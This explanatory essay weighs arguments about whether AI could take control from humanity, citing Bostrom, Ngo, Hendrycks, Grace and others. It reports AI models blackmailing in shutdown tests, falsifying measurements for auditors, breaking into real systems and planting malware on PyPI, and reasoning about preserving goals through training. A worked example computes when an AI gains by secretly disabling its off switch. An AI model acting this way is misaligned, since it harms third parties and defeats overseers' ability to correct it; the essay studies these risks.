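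Experiments with young children support the same view. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave similar tests to toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans. The toddlers did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but were much better at learning by watching someone else.

If human power comes mainly from culture, then an AI system could be more intelligent than any individual person and still be unable to take control. But developers train AI systems on an enormous amount of human writing, so the systems start with much of the knowledge that human culture took thousands of years to accumulate. They can also share what they learn more easily than people can because, as Hinton noticed, copies of one model can pool their knowledge directly.

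Ngo told Filan that people underrate how much cultural evolution contributed to human success. In his report, he expects copying, cultural learning and AI improving AI to be important in the step from human-level AGI to superintelligence. A million AI systems that learn from each other could build up knowledge that no human had read.

AIs would still lack the part of our culture that nobody has written down. The Yandruwandha's knowledge of food plants was not in any book Burke could have carried, and a chip factory also depends on skills its engineers learn from each other on the job. Companies have a strong incentive to teach such skills to AI, so this gap is probably temporary.

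The evidence about culture therefore suggests that AI would have to be stronger than humanity as a whole, with its governments, armies, companies and stores of knowledge, and not just more intelligent than a person. An AI system that beats every expert in an exam is still far from that. Aguirre likewise defined superintelligence for the committee as AI that competes "with humanity as a whole".

Another reason to doubt that intelligence leads to control is that political leaders are rarely the most intelligent people in their countries. They have power because other people vote for them, work for them or obey them. The usual reply is that the differences in intelligence between people are tiny compared with the difference between people and gorillas, and that an AI, unlike a person, could make a million copies of itself. I. J. Good's machine could also improve its own design.

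The reply is reasonable, but even a superintelligence would need a way to turn its intelligence into power. It might invent new technology, earn money, persuade people or break into computers. People might also give it power. Krueger told the committee that even if companies kept control of superintelligent AI, he would expect it to replace people throughout society, and to take over political decisions because humans would be too slow to take part. This is gradual disempowerment, through which AI systems could gain control without fighting anyone.

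Ngo thinks AI systems would gain control through superhuman intelligence, better technology and better coordination. He thinks the likelihood of this depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly people restrict them and how well humans cooperate. Unlike gorillas, who never had control over anything similar, people have some control over all of these factors.

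### What gorillas could not do

In the same passage as his gorilla comparison, Bostrom wrote that we have one advantage, which is that we get to build the machines. AI developers decide what data to train a model on, what behaviour to reward and whether to release the result. Gorillas did not design humans, and if they had had that much influence over our ancestors, we could have turned out to be a very different species.

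A common reply is that developers don't design AI systems the way engineers design a bridge. Krueger told the committee that deep learning systems are "grown—not built", and that nobody fully understands how they work. Ngo likewise thinks we should see the scores used in training as tools that shape a system's motives, not as a specification the system will follow.

But people can shape something without understanding it. They turned wolves into dogs thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and most dogs are safe to live with. Breeders, though, could keep trying for hundreds of generations, and they were always more capable than the wolves. With AI, a similar process of trial and error could work well until the systems are powerful enough that people could not recover from one serious error.

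People can also look inside AI systems to some extent, whereas gorillas never had any access to human plans. MacAskill told Mounk that today's reasoning models have to write out long chains of reasoning to do their best work. They mostly write in English, though it can be very hard to follow. If a model writes that it will deceive its users because it thinks nobody is watching, its developers can read that.

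Researchers can also change what a model is thinking about. Anthropic once altered its model Claude so that it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model seemed confused about why. MacAskill hopes researchers will learn to use such methods to make a model believe it has a chance to escape, then see what it does. A lie detector for AI might also be possible, but nobody had found one when he spoke to Mounk.

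These methods could stop working. Models that reasoned in long strings of numbers might be more efficient than models that reason in English, but nobody could read their reasoning. MacAskill suggests that governments require companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Models have also become good at noticing when someone is testing them. Krueger added that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe.

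Humans can also pass laws, and AI systems need hardware that only a few companies can make. Aguirre told the committee that essentially one company builds the most advanced AI chips, using machines from one other company. He wants the chips to have a built-in switch so that someone could turn them off remotely, like a stolen phone. MacAskill suggested tracking where the chips are, which would make it easier for the United States and China to agree to slow down. Krueger would rather companies stopped making the chips altogether. If enough governments agreed, they could cut off the supply of new AI hardware, a kind of control that gorillas never had over human reproduction.

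Krueger and Aguirre both think that people have these options and are not using them. Ngo told Filan that he expected some warning before AGI, but thought it might last only a couple of years, while the world took decades to take global warming seriously. It took months or years to change people's thinking even about coronavirus, which was already killing people.

The differences between our situation and that of gorillas are a good reason to reject the idea that AI takeover is inevitable. They matter most while AI systems still depend on us and are not much more capable than we are. If we waste that period, the comparison with gorillas becomes more accurate, because a superintelligence might hide its plans, find ways around laws and build its own factories.

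### Whether AI systems would side with each other

Humans and AI systems may not form two opposing sides, although the word "species" suggests they would. An AI system made by Google has no obvious reason to feel loyal to one made by OpenAI. Some AI systems might help people control the others, whereas gorillas had no human allies until conservationists began to protect them.

Copies of the same model might cooperate more than humans do, depending on what they want. If every copy wants as many mathematics problems as possible to be solved, they share an aim, and one would let itself be switched off if that helped the others solve more. But if each copy wants to keep itself running, they want different things even though they are identical, and they would compete for computers.

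Ngo thinks having many AGIs would add little safety. Models are cheap to copy, so companies will run many copies, and if the original is misaligned, the copies will be too. He told Filan that it would be a mistake to leave the alignment problem unsolved for a single system and hope that "messy" interactions between many systems will protect us. This seems right for copies of one model, but it is less convincing for models from rival companies, which could catch each other's bad behaviour. Even so, those models might share the same faults, because companies train them on similar data with similar methods.

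Tegmark gave the committee evidence that AI systems might act together. More than a million AI agents had been posting on Moltbook, a social network for them, and some discussed getting rid of humans or talking where humans couldn't read their messages. This evidence is weak because people set up the agents and could tell them what to post, and because language models are trained on many stories about robot rebellions. The posts show that AI agents can talk about acting together against people, but not that they would do it if the stakes were real.

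The second species argument doesn't depend on AI systems being united. Humans never united against gorillas. The farmers who cleared the gorillas' forests, the hunters who shot them and the armies that fought near their habitat had little in common and were often enemies. The gorillas lost anyway, because none of these people gave much thought to what was good for gorillas.

Humans are not united either, and some would probably side with AI systems against other humans. Hernán Cortés had only about a thousand Spaniards with him when he captured the Aztec capital in 1521, but tens of thousands of local people fought alongside them because they hated Aztec rule. Spain then ruled these allies as well as the Aztecs. A government that relied on powerful AI to defeat a rival could make the same mistake.

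A divided group of AI systems would be much less dangerous if some of them really wanted what people want. Those systems could warn us about the others, help us design better safeguards and defend us. If all the systems had aims that conflicted with ours, fighting among them might delay a takeover, but the winner would have no reason to give control back to us.

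## Whether AI systems would have aims that conflict with ours

An AI system could be far more intelligent than we are and still be harmless if it only did its immediate task. Ngo's argument therefore also requires AI systems to pursue large-scale goals that conflict with ours. A goal is large-scale if it concerns a big part of the world or a long time. A chess program's goal is limited to winning the game. An AI with the goal of making one company dominate its market for thirty years would have reason to take into account laws, rivals and anyone who might switch it off.

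Goals on that scale can conflict even when they sound compatible. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Everything could be a red cube, but they would still compete if both projects needed the same scarce energy.

### How training could produce such goals

Reinforcement learning makes an AI system more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If every task is short, the system can do well without having any aim beyond its next answer. But customers want AI that can take over whole projects, so developers have a reason to reward results that take long-term planning. For example, a developer might train an AI on thousands of simulated companies and reward it for the profit each one has made after ten years. To score well, the AI would have to learn to raise money,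 keep its options open and stay in charge. It might come to pursue those things for their own sake, in the real world as well as in the simulation.

The developers would also have trouble telling what an AI wanted. An AI that cares about the company, one that cares about the profit figure and one that cares about its score would all behave the same way until they got a chance to tamper with the accounts. Something similar happened with humans. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, partly by giving us a desire for sex, but people with contraceptives can satisfy that desire without having children.

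In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program quit before the tests could fail. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Claude's development, where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. According to International Business Times UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers told the model in advance that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour went away.

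So training can give a model broad tendencies that its developers never meant to reward. But the researchers deliberately taught this model the tricks, and sabotaging a tool during a task is very different from having a plan for the next thirty years.

### Instrumental convergence

Even a system whose goals have nothing to do with power could have reasons to seek it. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted this. He thought that even a chess-playing robot might resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it couldn't win games while off, and might break into other computers, because more computing power would help it win more games.

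Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the name instrumental convergence to the idea that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate goals. He listed five: staying in existence, keeping its final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with almost everything else they want, not because they have a drive to file them.

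Suppose, for example, that an AI's only aim is to finish a vaccine trial by December. It has a 90% chance of managing this if it keeps running. But there is a 20% chance that its developers will switch it off in June and hand the work to a weaker system, which has only a 60% chance. If the AI leaves its off switch alone, the chance of success is

(0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 60%) = 84%

An AI system might have a 90% chance of achieving its goal if it secretly disables its off switch, and a lower chance if it doesn't. It would then have a reason to disable the switch, although it doesn't fear death or enjoy power. With similar numbers, it would have the same reason if it wanted to win a lawsuit or build a bridge.

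Now suppose that the developers might catch the AI tampering, and would then cancel the trial. If the chance of this is 30%, tampering gives only 0.7 × 90% = 63%, and the AI does better by leaving the switch alone. Tampering is the better choice only when the chance of being caught is below about 7%. An AI could therefore behave well for years and start tampering once it was good enough at hiding it, without any change in its aims. Bostrom makes the same point about an AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It would cooperate with people until it expected to get more digits by destroying them.

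Even an AI with a modest goal may seek more resources. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again, because it could never be certain that there were 32. It would stop only if checking had some drawback or it had something better to do.

Bostrom also gave reasons the thesis might fail in particular cases. An agent with equally powerful rivals may have more to lose than to gain by expanding. And agents sometimes choose to change their own goals, as people do when they decide to have a child, knowing they will come to value the child for its own sake.

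### The objection from evolution

Many critics think that fears of AI takeover wrongly attribute animal drives to machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Our ancestors were often violent primates who used intelligence to gain rank and have more children, so we tend to link intelligence with dominance. Elephants and orangutans are also intelligent, but female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, and orangutans mostly live alone. Males of both species fight over mates, which LeCun and Zador see as a sign that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They argue that AI systems never needed a survival instinct because they didn't go through natural selection.

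Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He adds that an AI smart enough to take over the world would understand that people who asked for paperclips didn't want to be turned into them. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the word "goal" is misleading. He distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which come with a sense of self and a deep urge to survive, from the narrow targets that people give to machines.

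Pinker's point about paperclips is the easiest to answer. The AI might understand what people meant and not care, just as people who understand evolution still use contraceptives.

Stuart Russell replied to the main objection in a public Facebook exchange with LeCun and Zador. He argued that a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even though it didn't evolve. LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would build a powerful machine without putting safeguards into its objective.

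A safeguard could work if the AI running the vaccine trial also disliked defying its developers. Suppose it dislikes this as much as a fall of 10 percentage points in the chance of success. Disabling the switch is then worth 90 − 10 = 80 to it, and leaving the switch alone is worth 84, so it won't disable the switch even if nobody could ever catch it. Most people have values like this. A stolen million dollars would help with nearly any ambition, but few people steal. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's depend on what it means to "promote" a goal. An action can make success slightly more likely and still not be worth taking.

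Instrumental convergence refutes the claim that only evolution could make a machine seek power, but it doesn't show that real AI systems will seek it. That depends on whether developers can give them a reliable dislike of defying people. LeCun's answer assumes that designers choose a machine's objective, but they can only shape it through training.

### Doubts from inside the movement

Some of the most careful criticism has come from people who work on AI risk. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, told 80,000 Hours in 2020 that the classic arguments had received surprisingly little scrutiny, given how many people had chosen careers because of them. He thought their proponents moved too quickly from the claim that most possible goals would be dangerous in a powerful AI to the claim that the AI we build will probably have dangerous goals. Similarly, most ways of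 assembling aircraft parts produce something that can't fly, but we can infer very little from that about the aircraft engineers build.

Garfinkel also suspected that making an AI capable and giving it the right goals might be parts of the same job. If you reward a cleaning robot only for removing dust, it might throw away your papers and rip up the cushions. To make a robot that anyone would buy, its makers would first have to solve much of the problem of teaching it what people want from a clean house. This is a good reason to expect companies to fix the faults that customers notice, but it is less reassuring about an AI that behaves well only because people are watching. Garfinkel didn't think the risk was negligible, and said that the world should spend at least as much on it as a studio had spent on the film *The Boss Baby*.

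Grace runs AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Her first objection is that the term "goal-directed" is vague. The classic argument concerns an agent that judges everything by one standard and always takes the best option. No real system could do that, because it would take too much computation. Real systems lie on a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end, a thermostat that also controls the windows is further along, and a machine that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees is near the other end.

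Grace thinks companies may want something well short of the mining empire, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. An AI could plan Walmart's strategy and forecast its sales without considering whether to manipulate everyone's brains. This still describes most AI agents fairly well. But she also imagined that customers would mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, like an image generator, whereas companies have since put enormous effort into selling agents.

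She also doubts that an AI's values would have to match ours exactly. People have different values, and a future that someone else chose wouldn't necessarily be a disaster. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because a set of values that left out something like boredom might favour a future of one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators almost never leave out the nose. People forget parts when they try to write down human values from memory, whereas a system that learns from many examples tends to get everything roughly right.

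An image generator, however, is trained to produce typical faces. Searching instead for the image that a recognition program rates as most like some object can produce a pattern that looks to a person like television static. A powerful agent would also search for whatever scored highest by its own standards, so small errors in its values could matter much more than small errors in a generated face.

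Grace's point about time is harder to answer. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't stop to raise money for better chess lessons. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to finish this week's work has little reason to take over the world. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies have little reason to train AI to do so. Short deadlines make a struggle for the whole future much less likely, but they don't remove every conflict. The AI running the vaccine trial had a goal that extended only to December, and it still had a reason to disable its off switch.

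Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argued that existing work had already dealt with some of these objections and that the others could be avoided by slightly changing the argument. They thought current alignment techniques probably wouldn't be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reasoned from how organisations adopt technology, rather than from what an ideal agent would do. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people learned to use them. They thought the story of the paperclip AI relied on a strange idea of how people would use such a machine. It would have to prove itself in less important jobs long before anyone let it make important decisions, and a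 system that took its instructions so literally would fail in those jobs. They also argued that a model's good values should not be the main defence. Companies and governments can limit what AI systems have access to, monitor them, and make other systems harder to attack.

That is sensible advice and works well against careless AI, but less well against an AI that can tell an unimportant job from an important one. The AI running the vaccine trial would pass every test in which it expected misbehavior to be caught.

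Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that by "normal" they didn't mean predictable or unimportant. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over within a few years. Lifland, who made the comparison with bed nets, co-wrote the scenario. Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI systems shouldn't control critical infrastructure or make important decisions. They also agreed that AGI in the strong sense wouldn't be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how quickly such AI will come and how much power people will hand to it.

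### Tests in invented situations

In 2025, Anthropic tested how 16 models from several companies behaved when they faced a threat. In the best-known test, the model managed email for an invented company and read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of tests, mostly when it faced replacement or a conflict between goals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so about as often, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80% of tests. When the researchers removed both the threat and the goal conflict, the models didn't blackmail anyone.

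Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", her trainers thought she had invented a name for it, but she may only have been signing about the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace later found from videotapes that another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, had often copied signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues think that studies of AI scheming also rely too much on striking anecdotes, lack proper control conditions, and describe models as if they had human motives. They argue that researchers need better evidence, but don't claim that AI can't scheme.

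Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the blackmail tests, which had a control condition and many runs. But the researchers had written a story that left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, and the model may have produced blackmail because it fit the story. In a follow-up, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is some evidence that it wasn't just continuing a story, though a model's statements about its beliefs may be wrong.

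Anthropic's own explanation is closer to Nim's copying. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. If that is right, LeCun and Zador were correct that AI has no survival instinct of its own, but it can learn to imitate ours. The distinction makes no difference to an executive who receives a blackmail threat. The tests can't show that the model wanted to survive before it read those emails, or that it would still want to in its next task.

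The goals that testers supply also make a large difference. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5 would falsify measurements to get past an auditor. But *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* notes that the model's instructions significantly influenced how much it deceived, particularly when they told it that it had only one goal. Later studies have looked for motives that nobody supplied. In 2026, Anthropic described cases in which models altered records or hid changes to code, and gave protecting another model as an example of the motives involved.

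### Incidents on real computers

Models have since caused trouble outside invented companies. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found four incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. Each began as an exercise in which Claude had to find a secret piece of data on a simulated network. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration mistake.

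In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant malicious software in PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python code. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. When that failed, it found a free email service. Fifteen systems installed the software, and Claude used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

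This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Claude looked for money because money would help it finish the exercise, though nobody had told it to want money and evolution hadn't made it greedy. Its final goal was still the one people had given it. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, cooperation between copies of Claude, or attempts to evade oversight.

Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so perhaps it thought nobody would get hurt. To check, researchers restarted it from points in the middle of the incident and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. It became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Those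 figures are hard to interpret, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was a simulation.

The British government's AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and several of his co-authors worked, ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5 and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

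*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes milder cases from other tests and from everyday work inside Anthropic. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

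The October report gives examples but no rates, so it doesn't show how often Claude does such things. Together with the break-ins, it is good evidence that models will overstep their limits to finish a job. But a model can do all this with no aim beyond the job, so this behavior is poor evidence of lasting aims. A model that behaved this way while running a company for ten years could still be very dangerous, even if its owners had chosen the goal.

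### Models that think about their own training

An AI that wanted to keep its aims would have to think about how training might change them. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned about the effects of training in this way. It considered that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more common, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. The two Apollo researchers were reading records of standard tests and hadn't tried to produce the behaviour, which appeared even in tasks that never mentioned training.

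This resembles Bostrom's intermediate goal of keeping one's final goals unchanged. In the examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to think it was protecting goals that its developers wanted it to have. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so that training wouldn't change those goals. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit developed from the model's efforts to work out what would earn it a reward. OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in an internal model, which sometimes asked its developers to exclude its outputs from training.

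Nobody set these situations up, so it is harder to argue that the researchers supplied the motive. But the striking passages were picked from a large number of records, which is roughly how Washoe's trainers came to believe in the "water bird". The passages show that models can think about protecting a goal, but they don't show that models keep one goal from task to task. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said that models at the time didn't really pursue coherent goals across contexts, so his team was testing for covert actions instead.

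To find a lasting aim, researchers would need to see a model favour the same outcome in many unrelated tasks, without being prompted to and with a lower score as a result. This may become harder to test. OpenAI found that by the end of one training run, a model's reasoning about what its testers might be looking for had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it treated the task as a test.

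## Natural selection and the race between developers

Instrumental convergence concerns an AI that seeks power or survival because it works out that this would help it reach its goal. AI systems could also come to seek power or survival without this reasoning, if people kept copying the ones that happened to do so.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by another male, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. The behaviour spread because males that killed cubs had more young of their own, whether or not they understood why. If both of Hendrycks's claims are right, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers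 build unselfish ones.

### What selection needs

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet them all:

- **Variation.** The systems differ from each other. A bank, an army and a games studio want different things from AI, and each adapts the model it buys.
- **Retention.** New systems resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse code, data and training methods, even when they train a model from scratch.
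- **Differences in fitness.** Some systems spread more than others, because people buy, copy and imitate them more.

These conditions are easy to meet. One of Hendrycks's examples is web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. Browsers meet the conditions without threatening humanity, so Hendrycks also has to show that the traits that spread among AI systems will be dangerous.

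He gives several reasons to expect this. If a company uses one AI system that is easy to switch off and another that runs half its daily operations, it will drop the first when it wants to cut back. If one firm tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its AI not to get caught, the rival's AI has more options. It will therefore sometimes earn more, and other firms will copy it. An AI that only seems useful may also spread as well as one that is useful.

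Hendrycks uses "selfish" for anything that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system's intentions. An AI that takes over someone's job often counts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which repeats the argument, also counts an AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems that are harder to understand. The spreadsheet programs that replaced bookkeepers were selfish by that standard. Selfish AI in this sense is spreading, but we can infer little from that about whether AI systems will resist human control.

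Evolution can also produce kindness. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for neighbours that failed to feed that night. Hendrycks doubts that AI systems would evolve similar kindness towards us. Animals help those that might return the favour, but AI systems far more capable than humans would need little from us. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems would be much more like each other than like people. This is a fair point about kindness that evolves by itself, but developers train AI systems to be helpful.

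### How quickly a trait could spread

Even a small advantage can matter a great deal over many generations. In an invented example, 1% of the AI systems in use have some trait, and in each generation people make 10% more copies of a system with the trait than of a system without it. The ratio of systems with the trait to systems without it starts at 1 to 99, and each generation multiplies it by 1.1. After n generations the ratio is

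1.1^n ÷ 99

The trait reaches half of all systems when this ratio is 1, so 1.1^n = 99, and

n = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1 = 4.595 ÷ 0.0953 ≈ 48

| Generation | Share of systems with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | 49.5% |
| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | 99% |

Halfway to generation 48, the share is still only 9%, so people could easily miss what is happening. How much time they have to notice depends on the length of a generation. If each generation is a major new model, released every three months, 48 generations take 12 years. If an automated process produces a new generation by revising a company's AI agents every night, 48 generations take less than seven weeks.

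### What the Price equation adds

Hendrycks bases his claim that selection applies outside biology on an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970. In words, the average amount of a trait changes for two reasons: individuals with more of the trait may leave more successors, and successors may differ from the individuals they came from. In symbols,

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is how much of the trait a system has, w is how many successors it leaves, and a bar means an average. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of the two, which is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. E(w Δz) is the average change in the trait between a system and its successors, weighted by how many it leaves.

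In the example, a system with the trait has z = 1 and w = 1.1, and a system without it has z = 0 and w = 1. At the start, the mean fitness w̄ is 1.001 and the covariance of w and z is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.00099. If successors always have the same z as their predecessors, E(w Δz) is zero, and the share of systems with the trait rises from 1% to about 1.1%.

Suppose that developers dislike the trait and retraining removes it from 10% of the successors that would have had it. Then E(w Δz) is 0.01 × 1.1 × (−0.1) = −0.0011. This outweighs the covariance, so the trait slowly dies out, even though people still prefer to copy systems that have it. If retraining removes the trait from only 5% of those successors, it spreads until 45% of systems have it.

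The equation has no term for genes, so Hendrycks can apply it to software. It also shows that developers can defeat selection if they correct enough of each generation. But it is true by definition, like the formula for comparing causes, so it can't predict whether selfish AI will spread. That depends on whether people copy selfish systems more than others, and on how well developers correct them. Selection and retraining probably both work against misbehaviour that customers notice and dislike. They are less likely to work against flattery, or against a system that is hard to switch off because everyone relies on it.

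### Why a cautious company might cut corners

Hendrycks argues that competition among developers acts as natural selection on AI, and he thinks it has already made AI less safe. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read. Deep learning replaced such programs because it worked better, although nobody fully understands the systems it produces.

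A company can take part in this while sincerely preferring caution. Imagine two companies that can each either test a new model for another six months or release it now. They are competing for a market worth 100. If they release at the same time, each gets 50. If only one releases early, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each early release also adds a risk of disaster, which costs both companies 15 on average. The table shows what one company can expect:

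| | Rival tests | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **It tests** | 50 | 20 − 15 = 5 |
| **It releases early** | 80 − 15 = 65 | 50 − 30 = 20 |

Each company gets 15 more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. So both release early and get 20 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Governments can face the same problem. Hendrycks imagines a war in which generals think that they will certainly lose unless they give AI more control over their weapons, but that doing so carries a 10% risk of losing control of the AI. They might accept the risk, even though losing control could kill everyone.

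In the example with two companies, a penalty of more than 15 for releasing early would make both of them test. The penalty could be a regulator's fine or liability for the harm a company causes. The companies could also agree to test and to punish violations, but they would need a way to detect them. If the penalty is 30, inspectors have to catch more than half of the violations to keep the expected penalty above 15.

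Liability works best for moderate harms, because a company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns, and nobody could sue it after human extinction. Companies that expect to compete for decades have a reason to keep their agreements, because their rivals can retaliate later. But if they think the first company to build superintelligence will win permanently, they have much less reason to worry about retaliation.

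### The calls to slow down

Many leaders of the race say they want it to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other on 12 September 2026. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning of the danger to humanity. Dario Amodei published a plan for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk also said AI development needed to slow.

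Any of these companies could have slowed down alone, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the proposals depend on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation, as you would expect in a prisoner's dilemma. The obstacles include competition with China, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were also racing to go public, though OpenAI said it would hold off in 2026 while it worked on safety.

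The calls for a slowdown may not be purely about safety. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether they are a "strategic retreat". A slowdown could suit companies that are already ahead, especially if it made it harder for new rivals to catch up. But even a self-interested agreement could reduce the risk if it actually slowed the companies down.

In December, Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported that the two companies agreed on measurement but not on the limit. Measurement would help inspectors, but it doesn't change anyone's incentives until the companies also agree on what counts as a violation and what happens to a company that commits one.

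### Whether AI is more like a dog than a wolf

The main reply to Hendrycks is *The Selfish Machine?* by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding.

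Boudry and Friederich argue that the effects of selection depend on who controls reproduction. In the wild nobody does, so animals that look after themselves tend to leave more young. Breeders choose the traits they want, and AI companies are more like breeders. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 fought off other models and copied itself. Those people had good reason to reject a model that looked selfish or deceitful.

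Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI would always be safe. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI systems to be as deadly as possible.

They also doubt that competition always makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures led to expensive legal settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear energy became one of the safest ways to produce electricity, although its critics had predicted that competition would erode safety.

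These examples show that the right incentives can overcome the pressure of a race, but AI doesn't have all of those incentives yet. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers, and its other customers can switch airlines, whereas an AI disaster could kill people who never used the product. Aircraft and reactors also need official approval before they can operate. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told Huamani and Chan that we don't tolerate airline crashes but do tolerate significant AI failures.

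Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses, and harder to understand because its workings are opaque. They point out that animal and plant breeders also long worked without understanding the inner workings of what they bred, and that their experiments sometimes went wrong. Potato breeders, for example, often produced poisonous plants.

### What breeders can miss

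The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with domestication is too comforting. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They worry that one could lead to the other.

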